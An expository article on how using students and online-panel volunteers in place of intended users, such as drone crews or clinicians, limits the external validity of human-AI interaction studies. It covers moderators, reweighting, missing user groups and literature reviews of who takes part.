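# Unrepresentative participants in human-AI interaction research

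## The people in the study and the people who will use the system

Research on human-AI interaction studies whether people can operate AI systems and how much they come to trust and depend on them. In a typical experiment, a researcher gives volunteers a task and an AI system to help with it, varies something about the system or the training between groups, and compares the results. The volunteers are often students or members of an online panel such as Prolific, a pool of people who take part in internet studies for pay. But pilots, clinicians or intelligence analysts will use many of these systems, and results from the volunteers may not apply to them.

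A typical case is *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology on how best to prepare a person to work with an AI teammate before a mission. Participants played a computer game about military intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, which means watching an area and reporting what is there. The player flew one aircraft and a rule-based AI agent flew another. Together they had four minutes to identify targets, and the weapons of the hostile ones, without losing their aircraft. Beforehand, twenty people read a six-page document on how the agent made its decisions and what it was good and bad at, twenty flew a practice round with it, and twenty learned only the commands.

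Average scores over the four rounds hardly differed (1,275 to 1,295 points), but strategies did. Both prepared groups sent the agent after weapons more often. This was the dangerous part of the job, and the agent's tougher aircraft was better able to survive it. Those who had read the document also played more cautiously. The paper recommends a mix of documents, structured practice and free exploration for "high-stakes" work, defined as work in which poor performance can lead to injury, death or serious loss of resources.

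The participants were students and faculty of one university, aged 18 to 39. They had to play video games for at least an hour a week, or have done so in the past, and 55 of the 60 reported more than five hours. Real surveillance crews have different backgrounds. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet lists the drone's basic crew as a rated pilot and an enlisted sensor operator, and *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, adds an intelligence analyst. So far, fighter pilots have done the work of flying alongside semi-autonomous aircraft. In a 2025 Air Force exercise, an F-16C pilot and an F-15E pilot each controlled two of these aircraft, according to *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* (Hodges, 2025).

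The Georgia Tech experiment's finding about people who play video games has been turned into advice about operators, and that step needs its own argument. This doesn't make the experiment a bad one, and the paper itself notes that teamwork between AI and expert operators remains understudied.

### Teams, users and external validity

Human-machine teaming, or human-AI teaming, means one or more people and one or more AI systems working interdependently towards a shared goal. Researchers use the label loosely, as *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) shows in its review of 53 experimental papers that use it. In one paper, a person and an AI check faces at the door of a restricted building, and in another, two people and an AI take reconnaissance photographs from the air. The most common arrangement was one person and one AI playing a game. Hughes and Habli doubt that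 insights transfer freely between such different teams, and this doubt would apply even if every participant were a professional.

Intended users are the people who will use a system once it is in service, including those who have not yet been trained or hired. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), the international standard on usability, also includes people who work with a system's output, maintain the system, or train others to use it. A commander who acts on a surveillance report is therefore a user. A substitute participant is someone researchers test in place of an intended user, such as a student standing in for a pilot.

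Whether the substitution matters is a question of external validity, which is how far a result holds for people, tasks and times other than those in the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes its definition from the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell, who ask whether a causal relationship holds across different persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. Internal validity, by contrast, is whether the difference between the groups came from what the researcher varied. Bowers and colleagues protected it by balancing their three groups on gaming habits, AI experience, age, gender and general trust in automation. This made the groups comparable with one another, but it did not make them more comparable with a drone crew.

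The same guidelines recommend that a study state its population, task, AI system and period, and claim nothing beyond them without further evidence. Stated this way, the Georgia Tech result is that reading about an agent or practising with it led game-playing members of one university to give it more of the dangerous work over four short rounds.

### Why researchers test substitutes

Much of the reason is that studies need many participants to detect a difference. If two groups truly differ by *d* standard deviations on some outcome, a study needs about 15.7/*d*² people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. A medium effect of *d* = 0.5 requires 63 people per group. With 20 per group, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 or more. *Principles and Guidelines* asks for a stricter threshold of 0.5% for novel claims,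 which raises the requirement for *d* = 0.5 to about 107 per group.

Testing whether an effect differs between professionals and students takes far more participants. The study then has four groups instead of two, and each group must be twice as large to detect a difference of the same size. Even at the 5% threshold, the study needs about 250 professionals. That is nearly a fifth of the 1,300 drone pilots the U.S. Air Force had in 2016, when they were its largest group of pilots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

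They also had little time to take part in studies. In 2019 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For MQ-9 Crews, 2019 is Time to Reap Just Rewards* reported that constant combat operations had pushed most of the crews' upgrade training into combat flights. The pressure may have eased since, but crews who have to train during live missions are unlikely to join a university study. The simulator study by Agbeyibor and colleagues took two and a half hours per person and paid $50. Trainees may be easier to reach. Paczkowski's *49th OG trains sensor operators, produces instructors* reports that the MQ-9 school at Holloman Air Force Base graduates hundreds of students every year.

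Secrecy is harder to document. One small sign of it appears with Paczkowski's article, in a photograph of a student at the controls during drone training. According to the caption, the Air Force altered the picture for security purposes. A laboratory outside the military will often have to build its own imitation of such a workstation. One advantage is that Bowers and colleagues could publish all their code and data, which would be much harder in a study of serving crews on real displays.

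Some researchers use stand-ins to spare the intended users. *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* (2021), a survey of work on technology for disabled people, found proxies, such as carers or therapists, in 38 of 477 papers with user studies. The few papers that explained why cited reducing the burden on participants or getting around communication difficulties. In 32 of the 38, though, disabled people also took part, so the proxies supplemented their evidence, which is safer than the way most human-AI experiments use stand-ins.

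Sometimes researchers cannot recruit the intended users because nobody does the job yet. In slides on future crewed aircraft, Agbeyibor (2024) imagines an AI that does the flying and people on board who have no pilot training but know the mission well enough to guide or override it. Given all these reasons, it is unsurprising that 20 of the 22 reliance experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) tested novices.

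### What usability and trust depend on

Most of these studies concern two outcomes. The first is usability, which ISO defines as the extent to which specified users can use a system to reach specified goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a specified context. The standard, which ISO reconfirmed in 2023, adds that usability "is not an attribute of a product". A claim that an interface is usable is therefore incomplete unless it states who can use it and for what.

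Workload, the mental and physical demand that a task places on a person, depends on the participants in the same way. Researchers often measure it with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate their effort and frustration, among other things. In the Georgia Tech experiment, the practice-round group reported more effort and frustration than the other groups did. Those ratings came from people who had first seen the task that day. An operator who routinely scans maps might feel less effort, or might find a mouse-driven game more irritating than the real task.

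A system that tests well can also fail because of the setting in which it is used. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The causes had more to do with the clinics' surroundings and ways of working than with any difference between test participants and staff, and nobody found them until the system was in use.

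Trust is the other outcome, and researchers measure it in two ways that can give different results. They ask participants to rate their trust, usually on a questionnaire, or they record reliance, which is whether participants act on the system's output. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may have a low opinion of a system and still have to rely on it. Bowers and colleagues used both measures, giving players a trust questionnaire after the last round and logging how much freedom each player gave the agent.

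More trust is not always better, because the right amount depends on how good the system and the person are. If a system is right 80% of the time and people cannot tell its good advice from its bad, a student who would be right 60% of the time alone should always follow it, while an analyst who would be right 90% of the time alone should ignore it. Studying students in place of analysts therefore changes the right amount of trust.

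In practice people can sometimes tell. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong; over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. For a yes-or-no decision,

accuracy = *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*),

where *a* is the share of advice that is right, *c* the share of right advice that the person follows, and *w* the share of wrong advice that the person follows. Let *a* be 0.8 again, and let the student and the analyst each follow 90% of the right advice. The student also follows 70% of the wrong advice, the analyst 20%. (The numbers are invented.) The student then accepts 86% of all advice and is right 78% of the time, slightly worse than the AI alone. The analyst accepts 76% and is right 88% of the time. A study that recorded only agreement with the AI would find the student more trusting and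 would miss the rest.

Over-reliance has two well-known forms. In automation complacency, people detect faults less well when a machine does the monitoring than when they do it themselves. In automation bias, people use a machine's advice instead of looking for information themselves. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, reports something like complacency. In the study, 28 people with a mean age of 23 played an intelligence analyst beside an automated pilot. On a few occasions, the pilot's collision avoidance failed without warning and it flew on into the range of enemy ships. Participants who did not reroute it by hand took damage. The researchers interpreted this as over-reliance. Trained analysts might have watched the pilot more closely, knowing what such ships can do, or less closely after a few hundred uneventful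 flights.

### Five kinds of mismatch

Participants can differ from intended users in their skill at the task, their experience with AI, what is at stake for them, and their background. They can also differ because users change over time.

**Skill** is the mismatch that readers notice first, and it has several parts. Of the 27 people whose data Agbeyibor and colleagues analysed in their simulator study, 22 had never flown and one held a pilot's licence. This is a fair match for an aircraft that flies itself, since the study was about non-pilots. But the aircraft's future crew would know the surveillance mission, whereas these volunteers encountered it in scenarios that the laboratory had developed with a serving Navy pilot. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends that researchers report knowledge of the domain, of AI and of data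 analysis separately, using objective indicators such as years of experience or certificates alongside participants' self-ratings.

**Experience with AI** may reverse a result. Bowers and colleagues gave their participants a three-question quiz on what the agent would do next. Among people with no AI background, those who had read the document or practised averaged 2.11 correct answers, against 1.14 for those who had done neither. Among people with an AI background, the averages were 1.45 with preparation and 1.69 without. Preparation seems to have helped people with no AI background and made no difference to the others, or slightly harmed their scores, perhaps because they assumed that the agent worked like other AI they knew. The groups were small, and Bowers and colleagues call the trend weak. If it is real, AI experience is a moderator, a trait of the participants that changes the size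 or direction of an effect, and an air force choosing a training method would need to know whether its crews have that experience.

**Stakes** are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. In the Georgia Tech game, players lost 400 points if they lost their aircraft, and the top fifth earned a 25% bonus. The bonus rewarded taking risks, because cautious players typically finished a round on about 1,300 points and only those who took risks themselves could go much higher. No real crew works under that incentive, and appetite for risk was one of the things the study set out to compare. Studies that describe high stakes to their participants have the same problem. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) examined trust across settings with different stakes, but in both of its studies online participants judged simulated workflows and had nothing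 to lose in either setting.

**Background** includes age, sex, country and education, and *Principles and Guidelines* warns in particular against relying heavily on Western, educated, well-off samples. Background also includes temperament, which is harder to see in a table of participants. Seven of the Georgia Tech players micromanaged the agent so persistently that they neglected their own aircraft, and some of them failed the round. Bowers and colleagues wonder whether the traits behind this behavior are common in people who choose high-stakes careers. The experiment exaggerated the problem if military selection screens out such people, but it may have understated the problem if the work attracts them.

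Even a study that recruits the right people can become unrepresentative as users change. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), which calls AI literacy a "moving target", followed online creative communities and found that their discussions moved from access and setup to the tools' limits and ethics, with shifts clustering around events such as the launch of ChatGPT. Hobbyists and artists may change faster than air crews, who train to a syllabus. But *Principles and Guidelines* cites interviews with 16 practitioners who had run trials of AI assistance in fields from biosecurity to education, and they also struggled with shifting user baselines. *Synthetic TLX* (2026), a study of simulated agents as a way to forecast human workload, lists among the field's open problems how to keep evaluation sound as users' AI skills and attitudes change.

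Jobs change as well as people. If the aircraft in Agbeyibor's slides enter service, a study that recruited today's drone pilots would have tested experts in the part of the work that the AI took over.

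## When a mismatch between participants and users changes a result

A mismatch between participants and users biases an estimated effect only if the trait that differs is a moderator, meaning a trait that changes the effect. None of the mismatches described so far is therefore enough on its own to make a result wrong. Students are younger than drone crews, for instance, but if a clearer display helps 20-year-olds and 45-year-olds equally, a study of students will correctly estimate how much it helps.

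### How large the error is

Take an AI aid for a task with right and wrong answers. Suppose that the aid is right in 80% of cases and that everyone who has it follows it. Beginners, who get 70% of cases right on their own, gain 10 percentage points. Professionals, who get 82% right on their own, lose 2 points. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) What the aid does for a workforce then depends on who works there:

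effect among users = sum over groups of (group's share among users × effect in that group).

If beginners make up 20% of the workforce, the average effect is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−2) = +0.4 points. A laboratory whose participants are 90% beginners will measure 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−2) = +8.8 points, even with random assignment. That result is correct for the people in the study, but an employer who buys the aid because of it will see almost no improvement.

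The bias is the same sum with the difference in shares:

bias = sum over groups of ((share in the sample − share among users) × effect in that group).

The differences in shares add up to zero, so an effect that is the same in every group causes no bias. With only two groups, the bias is the difference in the share of beginners times the difference between the two groups' effects, here 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 points.

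Because the two differences multiply, the most visible mismatch may not cause the largest error. If an aid helps young people by 1 point more than old people, testing it only on young people when only old people do the job produces an error of 1 point. In the example above, getting the share of beginners wrong by 20 percentage points produces a larger error, 2.4 points.

### Levels and comparisons

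Suppose people rate two designs on a seven-point scale. Novices give design A a 6 and design B a 5, while professionals give them a 4 and a 3. A study of novices would overestimate how much professionals like either design but correctly estimate A's one-point advantage. If the professionals had instead given A a 3 and B a 4, expertise would moderate the comparison, and a researcher who studied only novices would pick the wrong design for professionals.

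Critics of student samples often have evidence only that students' average responses differ from other people's. Edlund and Nichols (2024), in *Student Samples in Research*, mention a study in which students rated restaurants differently from the general public. They point out that such a difference does not show that the relationship between two variables would also differ. They respond similarly to an older worry, that students' opinions are less settled than those of older adults. If this is true, experiments on students will exaggerate how readily people change their minds, but their findings about how minds change may still be correct.

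However, many claims about usability and workload, such as "operators found the system easy to use" or "workload stayed acceptable", are about whether a single system meets a standard. There is no second design to compare it with, so a shift in ratings can't cancel out. Any mismatch in a trait that affects ratings will therefore bias the result, whether or not the trait is a moderator. Opinion polls have the same weakness. Edlund and Nichols recall the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936, which drew on people who owned telephones or cars and wrongly predicted that Roosevelt would lose the presidential election.

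An aid's effect can also differ between two groups because their accuracy without it differs. Someone who already gets 95% of cases right cannot gain 10 percentage points from any aid. Whether the effect differs also depends on the scale used to measure it. An aid that halves everyone's errors takes beginners from 30% wrong to 15% and professionals from 18% to 9%. The proportional reduction is the same for both groups, but beginners gain 15 points and professionals gain 9. An employer who pays for each error will want the effect measured in points.

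### When convenience samples are good enough

Some experiments are meant to test a theory or to show that something can occur, even if it seldom does, rather than to estimate anything about a population. The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in 1983 that critics who fault laboratory studies for their samples or artificial settings often mistake this purpose. To test a theory, experimenters check whether what it predicts for the laboratory happens there. In *Beyond External Validity*, Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1983) made a similar argument about consumer research, that external validity matters less when researchers test a theory and should be considered when they ask how to apply it.

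For example, if 40 students follow a machine's plainly wrong advice without checking it, they disprove the general claim that people follow a machine's advice only after checking it, and it doesn't matter that they were students. Mook adds that an artificial sample or setting can sometimes strengthen a conclusion. If students with unlimited time and nothing else to do still miss an AI's errors, a busy operator may well miss them too, unless training makes up for the lack of time.

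This defence holds for the Georgia Tech experiment's finding that preparation can change how people divide work with an AI teammate, but not for the paper's advice about operators.

The evidence is reassuring for survey experiments, a large class of studies that do aim to draw conclusions about a population. *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) compared 27 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples with repeats of the same experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online panel. Most tested whether some piece of information or wording changed people's social and political attitudes. The paper estimated effects separately for up to 16 subgroups, defined by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party, giving 393 comparisons between a national sample and the panel. The two estimates differed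 significantly in 59 comparisons, or 15%. Chance alone would produce about 20, so some of the differences are probably real, but in no comparison did the two samples show statistically significant effects in opposite directions.

The effects may be much the same for everyone, or they may vary with traits unrelated to who joins an online panel. To find out which, Coppock and colleagues checked whether the subgroups that responded most strongly in the national version of an experiment also did so in the panel version. Mostly they did not, and the subgroup estimates clustered around the overall average. The effects therefore seem to have hardly varied, in which case the shares in the formula stop mattering. The paper is often summed up by its 101,745 survey responses, but according to *Errata*, a list of corrections from 2026, this total counts some survey waves several times and the analyses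 used 69,599 observations. The correction does not change the estimates.

There are good reasons not to extend this result to AI aids. Coppock and colleagues warn against using any convenience sample for any treatment. Their data covered only six background traits, each in two or three broad categories, and none was skill at a task. Forming an opinion about a news story requires no training. But the effect of an aid that supplies answers is a person's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it, and accuracy without it depends largely on skill. In the example above, beginners and professionals both follow the aid every time, yet the effects differ by 12 points. So even if people's reactions to AI were as uniform as their reactions to survey questions, its effect on their performance would still depend on how skilled they are.

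Outside surveys, results have not always generalised as well. In *Knowledge Decays*, Munger (2019) cites work by the economist Hunt Allcott on a programme tested at ten sites with 508,000 households in total. Predictions of its effect at other sites were off by roughly ten times the standard error, even though the researchers could adjust for differences between households.

### Reweighting a sample, and what it costs

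If the researchers recorded which participants were beginners, they can correct the estimate afterwards by weighting each participant by their group's share among users divided by its share in the sample. The weight is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, for beginners and 0.8/0.1, or 8, for professionals. The weighted average effect is then 0.4, the correct value for users.

The correction costs precision. One measure of the cost is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 100 participants it is

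100² / (90 × 0.222² + 10 × 8²) ≈ 15.5.

The reweighted study is about as precise as an unweighted study of 15 or 16 people, because ten professionals now carry 80% of the weight. If individual accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and half of each group works with the aid, the 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 0.4 runs from about −9.6 to +10.4. That is too wide to help decide whether to buy the aid. Recruiting 50 beginners and 50 professionals would have raised the effective sample size to 73.5.

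The same shortage of professionals makes it hard to tell that reweighting is necessary. With five professionals using the aid and five working without it, a test for moderation would miss the 12-point difference in the aid's effect between professionals and other participants more than half the time. Researchers who found no moderation and reported the unweighted 8.8 would be off by 8.4 points.

Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, reanalyzes an experiment in northern Uganda in which young adults who received a cash grant did 337 more hours of vocational training than those who did not, with a standard error of 16 hours. When Huang reweighted the 2,005 participants to resemble the rest of the region in age, gender, education and other traits, the estimate fell to 207 hours and the standard error rose to 68. The estimated effect on earnings fell by almost half, to barely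 more than its standard error.

Reweighting also works only if researchers measured the traits that the effect depends on. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, explain why with a trial run in Los Angeles to inform New York. If New Yorkers are older, the effect depends on age, and people of the same age respond alike in both cities, researchers can weight the effect at each age by New York's age distribution. But suppose they recorded only language skill, which is related to age but doesn't influence the outcome. New Yorkers might score higher because they are older, in which case the Los Angeles result needs adjusting. Or they might be the same age and learn languages earlier, in which case the result already holds for New York and reweighting by language skill would make it wrong. The recorded data look the same either way, so researchers need to know something about what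 causes the difference in scores.

Job titles, years of experience and test scores may all be stand-ins of this sort. A student may do well on a quiz about radar images because she learns rules quickly, and an analyst because he has seen thousands of images. If seeing thousands of images is what protects people from wrong advice, giving extra weight to high-scoring students won't make the sample respond as analysts would. Pearl and Bareinboim also show that the simple formula fails for any trait that the treatment changes. Researchers make this mistake when they reweight by how much participants trust an aid after using it, because the aid partly causes that trust.

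Even careful researchers will leave some moderators unmeasured. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (Asiaee, Pal and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to calculate how much these could change a result. After adjusting for the measured traits, the method allows every outcome to be up to Λ times more or less common among users than among participants, separately for people with and without the treatment. It then calculates the best and worst effects possible within those limits. Λ = 1 means that nothing important went unmeasured. The tipping point is the smallest Λ at which the treatment might have no effect among users.

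In the example, the aid reduced beginners' errors from 30% to 20%. Under Asiaee and colleagues' method, the tipping point for this gain is about 1.22, ignoring sampling error. If errors with the aid were 1.22 times as common among the workforce's beginners as among the laboratory's, and errors without it were less common by the same factor, both rates would be about 24.5% and the gain would disappear. This isn't a large difference between two groups of beginners, so the 10-point gain is less secure than it looks. The calculation is pessimistic in one way, because it assumes that the real users make fewer errors than the participants without the aid and more with it. A trait such as motivation would probably reduce errors in both conditions, so much of its effect would cancel in the comparison.

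### Users who are missing from the sample

Researchers can weight ten professionals to count as eighty, but they cannot weight a group that has no members in the sample. Reweighting therefore requires overlap, meaning that every kind of intended user has some counterpart among the participants.

The workforce in the example could also change. Some years after the study, 10% of users might be beginners, 40% professionals like the present ones, and 50% people who learned the job with the aid from their first day. This last group does not exist at the time of the study. Its members may turn out to be good at spotting the aid's mistakes, or they may never learn to work well without it. If the aid's effect on them could be anything from −10 to +10 points, they would contribute between −5 and +5 to the average. The two existing groups would contribute 0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × (−2) = +0.2, so the effect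 on the whole workforce would be between −4.8 and +5.2 points.

Testing a million of today's beginners and professionals would make the 0.2 more precise but would not narrow the range. No choice of weights can show whether the aid helps or harms. The limits of −10 and +10 are a judgement. If we know only that the new group's accuracy lies between 0 and 100%, the range is −49.8 to +50.2.

Huang shows that the error from leaving out a group depends on the group's share of the users and on how much the effect on that group differs from the effect on everyone else. Measuring the participants better does not remove this error. Everyone in the Ugandan experiment had completed a grant application, so the sample included nobody who lacked the motivation to complete one, and a perfect measure of motivation would not have helped. Likewise, the Georgia Tech experiment on game players provides no direct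 evidence about operators who have never played regularly. Participants who quit partway through a study cause the same problem, which is especially worrying when they quit because the system annoys them.

If the missing group is small, the range can still be informative. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, studied a related problem in which some people had no chance of receiving a treatment, or no chance of going without it. They estimate what the data can support and fill each gap with the best and the worst possible outcome. The width of the resulting range is proportional to the size of the uncovered group, and the direction of the effect is certain when this group is small relative to the effect in the data. In the example, today's beginners and professionals together gain 0.4 points on average, so the direction becomes uncertain if a new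 group fills more than about 4% of the jobs. If the average gain were 8 points, the new group could fill up to 44% of the jobs before the direction became uncertain.

Huang also recommends asking how different a missing group would have to be to overturn the result. In the example, the aid helps the future workforce as long as it lowers the new group's accuracy by no more than 0.4 points. People who design training may be able to judge whether this is likely. They should also keep in mind the difference between levels and comparisons. If people trained with the aid never learn to get more than 70% of cases right alone, the aid raises their accuracy by 10 points, but they will still do worse with it than today's professionals do without it.

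### Temporal validity

Munger calls the general problem temporal validity, meaning external validity when the setting of interest is in the future. The setting is always in the future, because people can apply a finding only after the study has ended. Researchers who worry about differences between places can run the study in more places, but they cannot collect data on a trait that nobody has yet. In Munger's example, studies of government censorship from before the mid-2000s included no people with smartphones, and once enough people carried cameras and internet access, censorship no longer worked as it had.

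Past data can predict future results when the data are varied and the future resembles some part of them. Munger describes a project that used census data from 166 country-year combinations to predict how the sexes of a family's first two children affect whether the parents have more. Models using more than 50 of these combinations generally gave unbiased predictions for the others. But in a country that strictly enforced a two-child limit, the effect would be zero regardless of the families' characteristics, and data from countries without such a limit could not have shown this.

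Changes in who the users are need a different remedy from changes in how they respond. If the workforce in the example shifts from 20% beginners to 50%, the effects already measured still apply, and reweighting them gives a gain of 4 points. If the professionals learn the aid's weaknesses and start to benefit from it, reweighting the old data won't show this, so researchers have to test professionals again. Munger argues that a single study is enough only if neither kind of change occurs, and he thinks this never happens with human behavior. When both occur, researchers need repeated studies on a pool of participants that they keep up to date, and a theory of which new traits to look for.

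How urgent this is depends on how quickly things change. *Bounding Knowledge Decay From Agnostic Temporal Generalization* derives limits, under stricter and looser assumptions, on how fast uncertainty about an effect grows as the estimate ages. Munger compares the speed of experimentation with the speed at which the thing under study drifts, in a more recent preprint that Rubin quotes in *Contained Experiments, Reproducibility Crisis?, Six Types of Metascience, and Personal Predictions*. AI aids are a hard case by that comparison, because a developer who updates an aid every few months may have changed it before a study of the earlier version is published.

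Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024), in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, find Munger too pessimistic. They agree that nobody can guarantee an effect will carry over to the future, but they don't think useful knowledge requires a guarantee. Many social changes happen because people learn and adapt to incentives, and researchers can study how people do this. One of their examples is the publication of death rates from surgery, which appears to have led to worse outcomes for sicker patients, partly because it rewarded hospitals for treating healthier ones. Someone who had thought about the hospitals' incentives could have predicted this before the rates were published.

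The same approach partly works for the imaginary aid. If everyone follows it every time, its effect on any group is 80% minus that group's accuracy without it. Suppose that people who learn the job with the aid will get between 70% and 80% of cases right without it. The effect on them is then between 0 and +10 percentage points, and the range for the whole workforce shrinks to between +0.2 and +5.2, so the aid helps overall. But this conclusion depends on the new users continuing to follow every suggestion, and years of working with the aid could easily change that.

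## Who takes part in published studies, and who the rules say should

Weighting cannot make up for intended users whom nobody tested, so it matters how often published studies leave them out. Several groups of researchers have reviewed the literature to count how often this happens.

### Real users and stand-ins in information technology

The largest of these counts, *Who is in the sample?* (Salminen and colleagues, 2022), covers 725 user studies from 628 articles on information technology published from 2013 to 2021. In 303 of the studies, the technology was for everyone, like a search page, so any participant counted as a real user. The other 422 studies were of technology for a particular group, such as nurses or hikers. Of these, 244 (58%) tested members of the intended group and 178 (42%) tested substitutes. The substitutes were students in 124 studies, crowdworkers (people recruited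 online, mostly for pay) in 42, and researchers in five. The remaining seven studies did not say who took part.

Salminen and colleagues also compared fields, and by their figures 90% of studies of recommender systems, which suggest films or products, tested real users. But 25 of those 29 studies were of technology for everyone, so their participants counted as real users automatically. Of the four studies with a particular group in mind, three tested substitutes. Leaving out technology for everyone gives a fairer comparison:

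| Field | Studies of technology for a particular group | Of these, tested substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual and augmented reality | 39 | 27 (69%) |
| Information processing and search | 46 | 30 (65%) |
| Data analysis and visualisation | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| Robotics and AI | 25 | 11 (44%) |
| Driving and transport | 22 | 6 (27%) |
| Health and accessibility | 56 | 10 (18%) |

Robotics and AI are close to the overall average. The low figure for health and accessibility fits the survey of accessibility research described earlier, in which few papers used proxies.

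These percentages depend on judgement. A student is a substitute in a test of software for experienced doctors, but a medical student about to graduate might count as a real user. One researcher classified all the studies and a second checked 50 articles. They agreed on most of them, and nearly all their disagreements were about whether a system was for everyone, the decision that most affects the result. About 85% of the articles appeared before 2019, so they are weak evidence of how researchers test today's AI systems.

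A count of this kind also doesn't show that the 178 studies reached wrong conclusions, because a difference between participants and users may not change the result. Salminen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers disagree about how much harm substitute participants do, and they consider substitutes acceptable in pilot and exploratory studies. Finding out whether a particular result is wrong requires testing the intended users too.

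One suggestion for researchers who can't recruit enough real users is to run the study on, say, 200 substitutes and then repeat it with 30 real users as a check. This would catch only large errors. If both studies compare two designs and split their participants evenly, they can reliably detect a difference between the effect on substitutes and the effect on real users only if it is about 1.1 standard deviations or more. Suppose students stand in for nurses, and a design helps the students by half a standard deviation. The check would probably reveal that the design harms nurses if the harm were slightly larger than that, but it could easily miss that the design does nothing for them.

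### Studies of trust, reliance and fairness

Reviews of research on AI have found even fewer experts. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) covered work from 2012 to mid-2022 on appropriate trust, which roughly means trust that matches how well the system performs. Of the 46 user studies in the review, 67% recruited non-experts. All the studies of automated driving recruited licensed drivers, but only three experiments on other topics recruited experts.

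Representative participants are easier to recruit for driving studies than for military ones, because automated cars are intended for ordinary drivers and most adults in many countries hold a licence. Sixteen of the studies used military tasks, such as reconnaissance or the remote operation of vehicles, but only one of the three experiments with experts did. Three further studies consulted medical, transport or military experts through interviews and design sessions instead of running a controlled experiment.

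Mehrotra and colleagues explain that researchers often design tasks that anyone can do without training, and that experts are hard to find. They also looked at what participants stood to lose, which was points in almost half of the studies and bonus pay in about a fifth. Only one study involved a task that was dangerous in itself, dismantling vehicle batteries for recycling.

The novices in 20 of the 22 reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed weren't necessarily substitutes for the intended users. Many AI systems are for people without special training, and a crowdworker is a good participant if the task is to judge the tone of a tweet. Raees and Papangelis also found that 45% of the studies set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, which is a better measure of mismatch. Half of the 22 papers list lay participants or irrelevant tasks as a limitation.

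Raees and Papangelis's selection criteria probably also lowered the number of experts in their review. They started with 729 search results and kept only experiments that measured appropriate reliance with objective numbers. These studies averaged 309 participants, which is feasible with an online panel but rarely with radiologists or pilots. The criteria would have excluded a study that interviewed a dozen professionals about their use of an AI system.

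A review with wider criteria found a more even mix. Van Berkel, Sarsenbayeva and Goncalves (2023), in *The methodology of studying fairness perceptions in Artificial Intelligence*, examined 200 papers on how people perceive AI, particularly its fairness. The papers came from two conferences, CHI, the main one on human-computer interaction, and FAccT, which is about fairness, accountability and transparency. They contained 283 studies:

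| Participants | Studies | Median number of people | Mean number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts and others with a direct stake | 82 | 16 | 40 |
| General public | 83 | 25 | 52 |
| Crowdworkers | 86 | 276 | 500 |
| People who build AI or interfaces | 31 | 21 | 37 |

Experts and crowdworkers appear in almost equal numbers of studies, but the crowdworker studies are much larger. Multiplying the number of studies for each group by their mean size gives an estimated share of about 83% of all participants for crowdworkers and about 6% for experts and stakeholders. The crowdworkers took part only in remote studies, which mostly produced statistics, while many of the experts gave interviews. A designer who wants to know what worries nurses about an AI system can therefore find research with nurses, but evidence on which of two designs works better will more often come from crowdworkers.

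This may be reasonable for questions about fairness. If a city wants to know whether residents would accept an algorithm that allocates housing, their opinions matter at least as much as those of the housing officers who operate it.

### Broad conclusions from narrow samples

A narrow sample does less damage if the researchers limit their conclusions to it. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, checked whether researchers did this in 220 papers with user studies of explainable AI, meaning systems that give people reasons for their output. Of these papers, 150 (68%) drew conclusions about people, users or some other group in general, and only 26 gave any reason for their sample size.

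Their standard was strict, since they counted a paper for a single broad sentence, even if the rest was carefully worded. One example is the claim that explanations "lead people to view errors as being 'less incorrect'". They would have accepted it if it had been in the past tense and about the participants. Some of the 150 papers may therefore have little wrong with them beyond a carelessly worded abstract, but designers and journalists often read only the abstract.

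Peters and Carman expected papers with broader conclusions to have larger samples. Among the 126 purely quantitative papers, the 99 with broad conclusions did not have significantly larger samples than the other 27 (p = 0.061), but the difference became significant when they left out papers that had not been peer reviewed (p = 0.027). There may well be a weak link between sample size and breadth of conclusions. But sample size is a poor guide to how far a result extends, because adding more crowdworkers to a sample does not make it more representative of intelligence analysts.

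More worryingly, of the 152 papers whose participants were all lay users, 107 gave no sign that the researchers had asked about a background in computing or AI, and 84 of those still drew broad conclusions. In the Georgia Tech experiment, preparation seemed to help only people without an AI background. If this pattern is common, results from "lay users" may depend on how many programmers happened to sign up, and nobody can check afterwards if the researchers didn't ask. Only 23 of the 220 papers dealt with domain experts such as clinicians or lawyers.

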